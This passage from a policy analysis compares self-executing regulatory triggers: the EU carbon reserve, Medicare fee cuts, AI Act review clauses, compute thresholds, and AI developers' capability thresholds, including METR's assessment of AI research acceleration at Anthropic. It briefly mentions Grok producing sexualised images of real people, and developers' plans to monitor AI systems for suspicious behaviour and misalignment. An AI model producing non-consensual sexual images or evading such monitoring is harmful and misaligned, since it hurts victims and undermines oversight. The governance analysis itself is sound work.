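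In 2015 the EU created the market stability reserve, which began operating in January 2019. Each year the European Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation. The rules then fix how many it must hold back from the next auctions:

- above 1,096 million in circulation, 24 per cent of the total;
- between 833 and 1,096 million, the amount above 833 million;
- between 400 and 833 million, none;
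- below 400 million, none, and the Commission releases 100 million from the reserve.

At the end of 2023, about 1,112 million allowances were in circulation in the EU carbon market. That was above the threshold of 1,096 million, so the Commission held back 267 million allowances, equal to 24% of those in circulation, over the twelve months from September 2024.

The Commission published eight such counts from 2018 to 2025, and each led to a withdrawal rather than a release.

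The EU had amended the reserve twice by then. In 2018, before the reserve began operating, legislators raised the withdrawal rate from 12 to 24 per cent until 2023 and provided for much of the reserve to be cancelled. About 2.5 billion allowances became invalid at the start of 2023. That year legislators extended the higher rate to 2030 and added the middle band.

The middle band removed a sudden jump in withdrawals at a surplus of 833 million allowances, which the first amendment had doubled. The original rules withdrew 12 per cent of the surplus but allowed no withdrawal smaller than 100 million, which set the threshold at 833 million. Once the rate doubled, a surplus of 832 million led to no withdrawal and one of 834 million led to a withdrawal of 200 million, so a few companies' trades near the threshold could have moved the whole market. Under the current rules, a surplus of 834 million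 leads to a withdrawal of 1 million, and the two formulas both give 263 million at a surplus of 1,096 million.

Frequent triggering doesn't show that the limits are right. The range of 400 to 833 million allowances was meant to leave power companies enough to cover electricity they had sold in advance. They need fewer as they burn less coal and gas, but the limits were the same in 2025 as in 2015. Allowance prices rose from under €10 in 2017 to about €100 in early 2023, which suggests that the reserve helped raise them, although a tighter emissions cap and expensive gas also contributed.

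### Why one trigger held and another did not

| | Computer export limit | Medicare formula | Carbon market reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cost | Exporters, if the limit stayed put | Doctors, through lower fees | Governments, with fewer allowances to sell; then companies, through the price |
| Measure | Precise, but a poor guide to military value | Precise, but beyond any one doctor's control | Precise, and close to the problem |
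| Who could override it | The President, after a report and a wait | Congress, by ordinary law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal |
| Record | Seven revisions, 1993–2002 | 1 of 14 cuts took effect | 8 of 8 withdrawals took effect |

All three measures gave a definite number, so clarity alone can't explain the results. Officials could calculate the Medicare cut to a tenth of a percentage point, and Congress cancelled it anyway.

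The costs differed more. Every doctor who treated Medicare patients could see the date and size of the next cut. Withdrawing allowances from the carbon market raises costs gradually, through a price that also moves for other reasons, and benefits companies that already hold spare allowances. Governments sell fewer allowances, but at a higher price.

The reserve is also harder to override than a Medicare cut, which Congress could cancel with one bill and both parties wanted to stop. Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the reserve but lost in 2018. In 2022, during the energy crisis, the Commission proposed selling allowances from the reserve to raise €20 billion for energy projects, but Parliament and the Council raised the money from other allowances instead.

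Three cases are too few to separate the effect of cost from that of the override, but other American triggers fit the cost explanation. A 2010 budget law orders automatic spending cuts when new legislation adds to the deficit, and Congress has repeatedly cancelled or postponed them. The Affordable Care Act, also from 2010, created a board to limit Medicare spending if growth passed a target. Congress abolished the board in 2018, before the trigger had been met or anyone had been appointed. By contrast, the indexing of tax brackets and the triggers that extend unemployment benefits have lasted for decades, and both leave people with more money. The 2013 spending cuts are a partial exception because they took effect, though Congress later softened them several times.

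A self-executing AI trigger of the kind Skladany proposes would probably be more like the Medicare formula. It would burden a few companies that could see it coming and lobby against it, and in the United States one ordinary law could cancel it. Legislators could reduce the pressure by making duties grow gradually as a model approaches the threshold, much as the EU replaced its sudden withdrawal of 200 million allowances with a gradual one. They could also keep postponed duties from accumulating, since each cancelled Medicare cut made the next one harder to accept.

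## What has happened to the clauses in AI law so far

The first AI revision clause to fall due was Article 112(1) of the EU AI Act, which requires a yearly assessment of the Act's prohibited practices and the high-risk uses in Annex III. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission adopted its first assessment on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months later.

The assessment was late on any reading of the Act, which calls for one "once a year" after its entry into force. If the first was due by August 2025, the Commission was more than nine months late. The Commission treats its next assessment as due in 2026, which implies that this one was due by the end of 2025. On that reading, it was more than four months late.

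### The first yearly assessment

The Act requires the Commission's AI Office to develop an objective method that lets outsiders take part. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Office used the views of member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents as evidence.

The Office consulted governments at four meetings in May and June 2025. Most of those at the meeting on prohibited practices saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, and nine governments confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change Annex III, and seven of them said so in writing.

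The consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and drew 547 responses, 150 of them from companies. Just over 10 per cent of respondents proposed new prohibitions, and around 20 per cent proposed additions to Annex III. These shares may understate the demand for change, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so many respondents may have skipped that question. If 300 did, the 55 or so who proposed new prohibitions would make up 22 per cent of those who answered.

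The incidents came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor uses software to collect reports of harm from AI, mainly from the news, and listed 3,791 incidents between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. Almost half fell outside the Act or came under other EU laws, such as those on copyright and data protection. About 10 per cent involved AI in regulated products such as medical devices and cars. Others concerned unlabelled deepfakes, or harms that had not yet happened.

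That left around 30 per cent, or roughly 1,100 incidents, for a closer look. About two-thirds of these involved practices that are prohibited or might deserve to be, and the rest fell within the areas covered by Annex III. The Commission gave only rough proportions because the database contains short, unverified summaries from all over the world. The data were also almost a year old when the assessment appeared.

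### Why the Commission decided to wait

The Commission recommended no amendment to either list. The table shows the main practices it picked out for monitoring or further analysis.

| Practice | Raised by | The Commission's response |
|---|---|---|
| AI for malware that could damage critical infrastructure | One member state | Other EU laws seem sufficient; monitor |
| Companion and therapy chatbots | One member state and consultation respondents | Existing rules cover some cases; collect evidence |
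| Emotion recognition in migration | Respondents | Already high-risk; no evidence that this is too weak |
| Manipulative or addictive design | Respondents | Existing bans cover the worst cases; monitor |
| Tenant screening, welfare benefits and more types of insurance | Respondents | Clarify in guidelines; collect data on harm |
| Debt collection | Respondents | Monitor use and harm |
| Scams and financial fraud | Respondents and incident data | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
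| Political disinformation | Incident data | Existing rules cover some cases; clarify in guidelines |
| Sexual deepfakes | Respondents and incident data | Existing bans do not apply; analyse further |

The usual reason for waiting was that it was too early to change the lists. The prohibitions had applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until August 2026. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems they cover. Member states said they had too little practical experience to judge either list.

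This is a reasonable argument about whether the rules work, but a weaker one about whether they cover the right things. A government can notice that a list leaves out something harmful before it has enforced the list. The Commission makes a similar point at the start of its report, where it explains that the Act's review provisions apply before the rules do.

The Commission also seems to have written parts of the report long before its adoption. According to the report, a fuller evaluation of the prohibitions will be possible only once they have applied for at least a year, but they had already applied for more than fifteen months by the date of adoption.

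The 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so the Commission won't have a full year of experience with those duties until the end of 2028. It could therefore cite lack of experience as a reason to leave Annex III alone in each of the assessments due in 2026, 2027 and 2028.

In some cases the Commission found the evidence insufficient. One government was concerned about AI that tailors lessons to people studying on their own. The Commission found no recorded incidents and concluded that most such systems pose less risk than the uses already in Annex III. It reached a similar view of cameras that detect traffic offences, because the offences usually lead to minor penalties.

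The Commission could place only some companion chatbots under the existing rules. A chatbot that treats a medical condition comes under medical device law, one that exploits a vulnerable user may already break the Act's prohibitions, and one that recognises emotions may be high-risk. The others probably don't belong to any area in Annex III, and the Commission deferred the question of new areas to the review due in August 2028.

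The assessment did lead to a plan for the AI Office to work with national authorities to collect more data on the practices in the table before the next assessment. Such data collection is part of what IRGC calls planned adaptive regulation, and it may make later assessments more useful than the first.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The clearest gap the Commission found concerned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It checked the existing prohibitions on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, but neither applied because these systems don't manipulate their victims into doing anything harmful. The Commission noted a "potential regulatory gap" but did not propose to close it.

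By then, Parliament and the Council had agreed to ban such systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | The Commission consults on its yearly assessment |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus, with no new prohibitions |
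| 13 March 2026 | The Council adds a ban on sexual deepfakes to its negotiating position |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament also backs a ban |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a deal |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission adopts its assessment and notes the gap |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions start to apply |

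A scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, probably prompted the ban. Grok had produced sexualised images of real people at users' request, and Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* describes the ban as coming "in the wake of the Grok scandal". The assessment can't have been the cause, because it came out more than two months after the Council had proposed a ban.

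The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation mentions the revision clause, Article 112(1), which keeps the prohibitions under review. It justifies the ban by the spread of these systems since 2024 and doesn't cite the Commission's findings. Commission officials took part in the negotiations and had been collecting evidence since mid-2025, so they may have shared some of it informally, but the published texts don't show that they did.

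The European Commission's assessment also did not reflect the deal. The Commission welcomed the agreement in a press release of 7 May, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), and mentioned the ban in the headline. The assessment it adopted thirteen days later doesn't mention the ban, and a footnote describes the Omnibus as still under negotiation.

This case shows why the revision rates in earlier sections may overstate the effect of reviews. The list of prohibitions changed seven weeks after a review that identified the same gap. A researcher who counted reviews followed by a changed rule would record a success, even though the review recommended no change and legislators agreed on one without it.

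An earlier assessment might have had more effect. The incident data ended in May 2025, before the scandal, and already included many sexual deepfakes. Consultation respondents had raised the problem by July. If the Commission had published its findings that autumn, it would have had to explain why its own November proposal didn't close the gap. Publication might not have led to a ban, but legislators would have had the evidence before the scandal, rather than getting it after they had reached a deal.

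The ban also became law unusually fast. The Act took more than three years to pass, but the Omnibus entered into force four and a half months after the Council adopted its position. Legislators hurried because the high-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. The ban could be included in the bill that postponed those duties, but the next gap in the law may not coincide with an urgent bill.

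### What the new prohibition requires

The ban is closer to a capability trigger than most of the clauses compared earlier. A developer breaks it by selling a system intended for making the banned material. A developer of a general image generator also breaks it if two conditions hold:

- the system's design, training or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification;
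- the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent that result and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Developers may still build systems with the underlying ability. But once a system can reliably produce the banned material, its developer must add safeguards before putting it on the European market. This duty applies without a prior finding by the Commission, so the condition is self-executing.

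The standard for safeguards can also change without a new law. Under the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Developers will therefore have to do more as filters and other safeguards improve.

Legislators could write this condition without a benchmark because the harmful output is easy to recognise. An investigator can ask an image generator for a banned picture and see whether it produces one. Testing whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon is much harder, so the ban may be a poor guide to how a trigger for that danger would work.

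### The 10^25 threshold

Article 112(1) doesn't cover the compute threshold for systemic-risk models, so the yearly assessment left it out. Reports in 2025 said the Commission planned to revise the threshold, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. The threshold remains 10^25 FLOP. If training runs have kept growing at the earlier rate of fourfold a year, the largest now use about 25 times as much compute as they did when the Act entered into force.

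Legislators did not use the Omnibus to set a deadline for revising the threshold. They rewrote parts of Article 97, which governs the Commission's delegated powers, and kept the power to amend the threshold, but added no date by which the Commission must use it. The same regulation sets several other deadlines for the Commission, including 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product-safety law and 2 September 2027 for guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale.

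Article 97 requires the Commission to report on its delegated powers by about 1 November 2028, nine months before both the end of their five-year term and the review of the whole Act. The report should cover the power over the threshold, but the Commission could probably satisfy the requirement by stating that it hasn't used that power.

Because Article 51(3) sets no date and requires no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the Commission has examined the figure and kept it or has put off examining it. They also can't calculate a firing rate.

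Some websites report that the Commission has designated particular models as posing systemic risk. Article 52 of the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, so a designation that can't be traced to the Commission is best treated as unconfirmed.

### The trigger that became a fixed date

The Commission proposed a real trigger for the high-risk duties, but the legislators rejected it. The duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Companies expected to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that set out how to meet a law's requirements. A company that follows them can presume that its system complies.

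*AI Act* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on how companies manage quality, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

The Commission's answer, in the proposal that the European Union published in November 2025, was to make the start of the duties depend on whether companies had the help they needed:

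1. The Commission would decide that adequate measures to support compliance were available. These could include standards, common specifications and its own guidelines.
2. The duties would start six months later for Annex III systems, and twelve months later for AI in regulated products.
3. If the Commission made no decision, or made one too late, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

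This resembles O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger but has the opposite default, because the duties would have started on the latest date even without a Commission finding.

The proposal's weak part was its measure, which didn't define "adequate" or say how many standards had to exist. The Commission would also have been judging its own work, because its guidelines counted towards the condition. If it had been slow to write them, it could have used their absence to justify a later start.

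The Council rejected the trigger on 13 March 2026, and two committees of Parliament rejected it five days later, by 101 votes to 9. According to a briefing by the European Union's parliamentary research service, the Council and the committees preferred to fix the start at the Commission's two latest dates. Small businesses and an EU advisory committee had supported a link to standards, while a trade association whose members include Google and Meta had asked for fixed dates.

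The reason was that both institutions worried companies wouldn't know when the rules would start (the law firm Covington's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, Inside Privacy, 2026). The full Parliament endorsed the fixed dates by 569 votes to 45 (the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

Under the European Union's adopted text, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They no longer depend on the readiness condition, which remains only as a statement in the preamble that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time.

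### What the fixed dates changed

The fixed dates are the latest ones in the proposal, so the legislators gave up any chance of an earlier start. The Annex III duties would have started earlier only if the Commission had found the measures adequate before 2 June 2027. It could have relied on guidelines to do so, but the record on standards made this unlikely. If there had been, say, a one-in-five chance of starting five months early, the trigger would have brought the duties forward by one month on average, but every company would have had to prepare for a start date that might move.

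The delay lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system sold before the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. Developers therefore have sixteen more months to release Annex III systems that may never have to meet the requirements.

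A fixed date removes one incentive for delay. Under the trigger, slow work by the standards bodies or the Commission would have delayed the duties until the latest date the law allowed. Now the duties start whether or not that work is finished, so companies that want standards have more reason to help complete them.

This depends on whether companies believe the date will hold. The original date of 2 August 2026 was also fixed, and legislators postponed it six days before it arrived. If most standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will have the same argument for another postponement. Congress repeatedly cancelled Medicare's fee cuts under similar pressure, but one postponement is not enough to show that the EU will do the same.

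The objection about uncertainty would also apply to a trigger based on what AI models can do. It would be stronger in one way, because standards bodies publish work plans, while nobody can predict exactly when models will gain a particular ability. It would be weaker in another, because a developer can test its own model before release and see a duty coming, while a company waiting for standards depends on other people's work. Drafters would still need to give companies enough notice, which the Commission's proposal did, and a clear measure, which it did not.

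### California's first report

To prepare for its first report on SB 53's definitions, due on 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology has invited public comment.

The Department's criteria probably favor keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations. The test in the federal order of June 2026 isn't a workable alternative because it is classified, so a developer couldn't use it to tell in advance whether California's law applied.

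Even a recommendation to change the definitions would take time to have any effect. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. By then SB 53 would have been in force for two years, and at the earlier growth rate the largest training runs would have grown about sixteenfold. The Legislature can make a law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

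In November 2026, before the first report was due, California separately took steps towards mandatory standards, which would go beyond the frameworks developers now write for themselves.

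## What AI companies did when their own capability thresholds were reached

The frameworks that AI developers write for themselves contain the capability triggers that have been in use longest. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs over the next eight months. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU later built on these frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

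### How a framework works

A framework names a dangerous capability, describes how the company will test for it, and sets out the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Once a model reached that threshold, Anthropic would have to apply its "ASL-3" safeguards, which are meant to prevent misuse by customers and theft of the model's parameters.

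Anthropic had to apply the safeguards unless its tests showed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. A lack of evidence therefore tightened the rule, whereas under the nine AI clauses compared earlier it leaves the existing rule unchanged.

OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with thresholds set below the dangerous level, so that its staff have time to prepare.

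### The first activations

The table lists the main early cases, based on the companies' own announcements and safety reports.

| Date | Model | Capability | Grounds | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber-attacks | Passed the early-warning test, but not the level itself | More frequent tests and faster work on safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Weapons | Anthropic could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards |
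| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Precaution, without definitive evidence | "High" safeguards |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons | Passed the early-warning test; further tests were inconclusive | Extra safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber-attacks | OpenAI could not rule it out | "High" safeguards |

No company in these cases concluded that its model definitely had the dangerous capability. Anthropic had ruled it out for earlier models and said only that it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4. If the companies had waited for proof, they would not have activated any of these safeguards. A legislature that wants a trigger to work early could likewise require developers to show that a threshold has not been crossed.

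The safeguards were also a fairly small burden. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on the day it released Claude Opus 4, so the trigger didn't delay the product. The main protection against misuse was a set of filters that block a narrow range of questions about weapons. In tests that Anthropic published earlier that year, similar filters added about 24 per cent to the computation needed to run a model and raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by about 0.4 percentage points.

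Eight days before the activation, Anthropic made one safeguard easier to meet. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required the ASL-3 security standard to stop theft by employees with standing access to the systems that process a model's parameters. The new standard may have been more realistic, since such employees are very hard to stop. But Anthropic could rewrite the requirement about a week before having to meet it, so it was not bound in the way a regulated firm is.

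### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy was strictest if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In that situation, the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and provides for regular risk reports with outside review. According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This trigger is much narrower, because a company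 that thinks it is level with a competitor doesn't have to delay development, however dangerous its models are.

Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company alone could make the world less safe. It warned that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

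Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some went further and concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving a personal view, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

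Karnofsky is right about the text of the earlier policy. A footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether the rest of the field adopts them.

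These clauses make sense if one unprotected model is enough to cause the harm, because a second company's safeguards then add little. But one careless developer can release all the others from their commitments. Suppose five companies each have a 90 per cent chance of keeping their safeguards, independently of the rest. The chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one drops its safeguards and allows the others to relax theirs. The clauses don't require the others to do so, so the actual damage could be smaller.

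Competition is a better reason to doubt voluntary triggers than statutory ones, because a law can impose the same duty on every developer that sells in a market. However, a national law leaves foreign developers free to compete in other markets.

Mowshowitz also accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since nobody would write strict rules that could never be relaxed. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that a company should need much stronger justification to change a rule because of an imminent event. A company should honor its threshold even when it thinks the case shouldn't count, because people under pressure to release a product will find reasons for an exception.

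Anthropic has revised its policy more often since it removed the pause commitment. The policy had four versions in the twenty months from September 2023 to May 2025, and five in the four and a half months from 24 February to 8 July 2026, judging by Anthropic's published list and the date of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Many people want AI law to be revised often, and some of these changes may have been improvements, but Anthropic is revising a rule that it has to follow itself.

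### The threshold for faster AI research

A threshold in version 3.4 concerns AI that speeds up AI development. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before.

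Anthropic must measure the doubling against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to bring still faster progress if it continues.

Anthropic changed its public position on this threshold several times in three months, including in documents it had to file before selling shares to the public.

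| Date in 2026 | Publication | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | AI has sped up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Share registration | Anthropic might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | Progress is about twice as fast as before |
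| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 November, Anthropic explained that it based its finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. This is compatible with the safety report of the day before, which covered a single model.

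A trigger based on expectation can take effect earlier than one based on a benchmark. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has doubled, the research behind it is already finished, so a rule triggered by the benchmark will always be late. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see how the company made it. Zinner points out that Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

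### METR's assessment

METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn. Its findings appear in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

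METR's main published measurement was a combined benchmark score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

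These figures don't establish whether Anthropic had already observed a doubling. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate is very close to a doubling. But if AI caused 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, progress without AI would have run at about 1.2 times the earlier rate, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times that. The policy requires both comparisons, which leaves room for a long argument about which baseline to use.

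Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also argues that a doubling is a late warning, because AI must speed up the researchers far more than twofold to produce it:

1. Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
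2. Better methods depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work done, so the researchers must do four to nine times as much.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, which raises the figure to perhaps ten.

Cotra calls the final number very uncertain, though it is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. If Cotra's number is roughly right, a law that used the same threshold would apply only after AI had transformed research inside the company.

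METR also examined whether Anthropic should have acted sooner. The private version of the August risk report was less reassuring than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it put the acceleration just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

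If they had, almost four months passed before Anthropic declared it. At double speed, that is eight months of progress at the earlier rate.

Outsiders without METR's access would have found the acceleration hard to notice. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a sustained acceleration depended on models that only Anthropic's staff were using.

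Even with METR's report, readers can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The worry is legitimate, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could add to the danger the threshold is meant to address. A government body could read the same material in confidence, as drug regulators read companies' trade secrets.

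### What followed from meeting the threshold

Very little happened immediately afterward. Anthropic said in its filing that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic's policy does include plans for this situation. The company intends to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models have the aims it intended, and internal testing that finds more weaknesses in its safeguards than its paid outside testers do. The policy also lists stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

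None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop or slow its research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already concluded from the original share registration that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The 14-day wait described above, which Anthropic promised later in November, is a partial exception.

Anthropic's policy no longer names a later point at which the company would have to stop regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic can reasonably argue that the threshold was meant as an early warning and that closer monitoring is the right response, but without a later stopping point, the purpose of the warning is unclear.

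### When one company writes, tests and obeys the rule

The companies activated their triggers when the safeguards were manageable and they could still sell the product. Anthropic removed the trigger that could have stopped it from training a model, and the one it met in November 2026 did not require it to do anything burdensome. Congress treated Medicare's fee cuts similarly. There are too few cases to be confident of this pattern, and a company with strong safety concerns might accept a real burden in future.

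Nobody can calculate the rate at which these triggers fire, because outsiders seldom learn when a company decided, perhaps wrongly, that its model fell short of a threshold. Companies announce only the thresholds they believe they have reached.

Outside reviewers have caught some errors. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

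However, METR reviews Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic could veto publication of an October review of a different part of the August report, though it made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The terms for the November assessment were better because METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, but Anthropic could still refuse individual requests for data. By contrast, America's air crash investigators don't need an airline's permission to investigate or publish.

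SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks, so it wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping a pause commitment. Anthropic also treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and publishes a separate framework to comply with SB 53.

In July 2025 a legislative committee proposed stronger checks that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their capability thresholds and what they did about it, and to undergo yearly outside audits from 2030 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The enacted law has no audit requirement. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), defends the law's reliance on companies as a way to gather evidence while they hold most of the expertise, but argues that California needs a stronger system for checking their claims.

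Securities law may have been a more effective check in November. Investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a share registration, which gave Anthropic's lawyers a reason to keep its account of the threshold up to date. Anthropic revised that account twice in fifteen days. But because the law protects investors, it could require Anthropic only to disclose that it had met the threshold, not to act on it.

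## Whether AI capability can be measured well enough to trigger a rule

Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not determine whether the company's progress had doubled. A regulator would usually have less information, whether it measured a model's training computation or tested the model's capabilities.

### Two kinds of drift

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date both because training runs grow and because methods improve. If the largest training runs start at the threshold and grow fourfold a year, they will use about 100 times the threshold amount after 3.3 years. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP will take 10^25 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, after three years.

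Over those three years, a threshold would have to rise 64-fold to keep picking out the largest models, but fall 27-fold to keep catching every model with a particular ability. A single threshold cannot do both, so legislators have to choose one purpose.

The real rates are probably higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold. At fivefold growth, the largest training runs would go from a fixed threshold to 100 times that threshold in 2.9 years.

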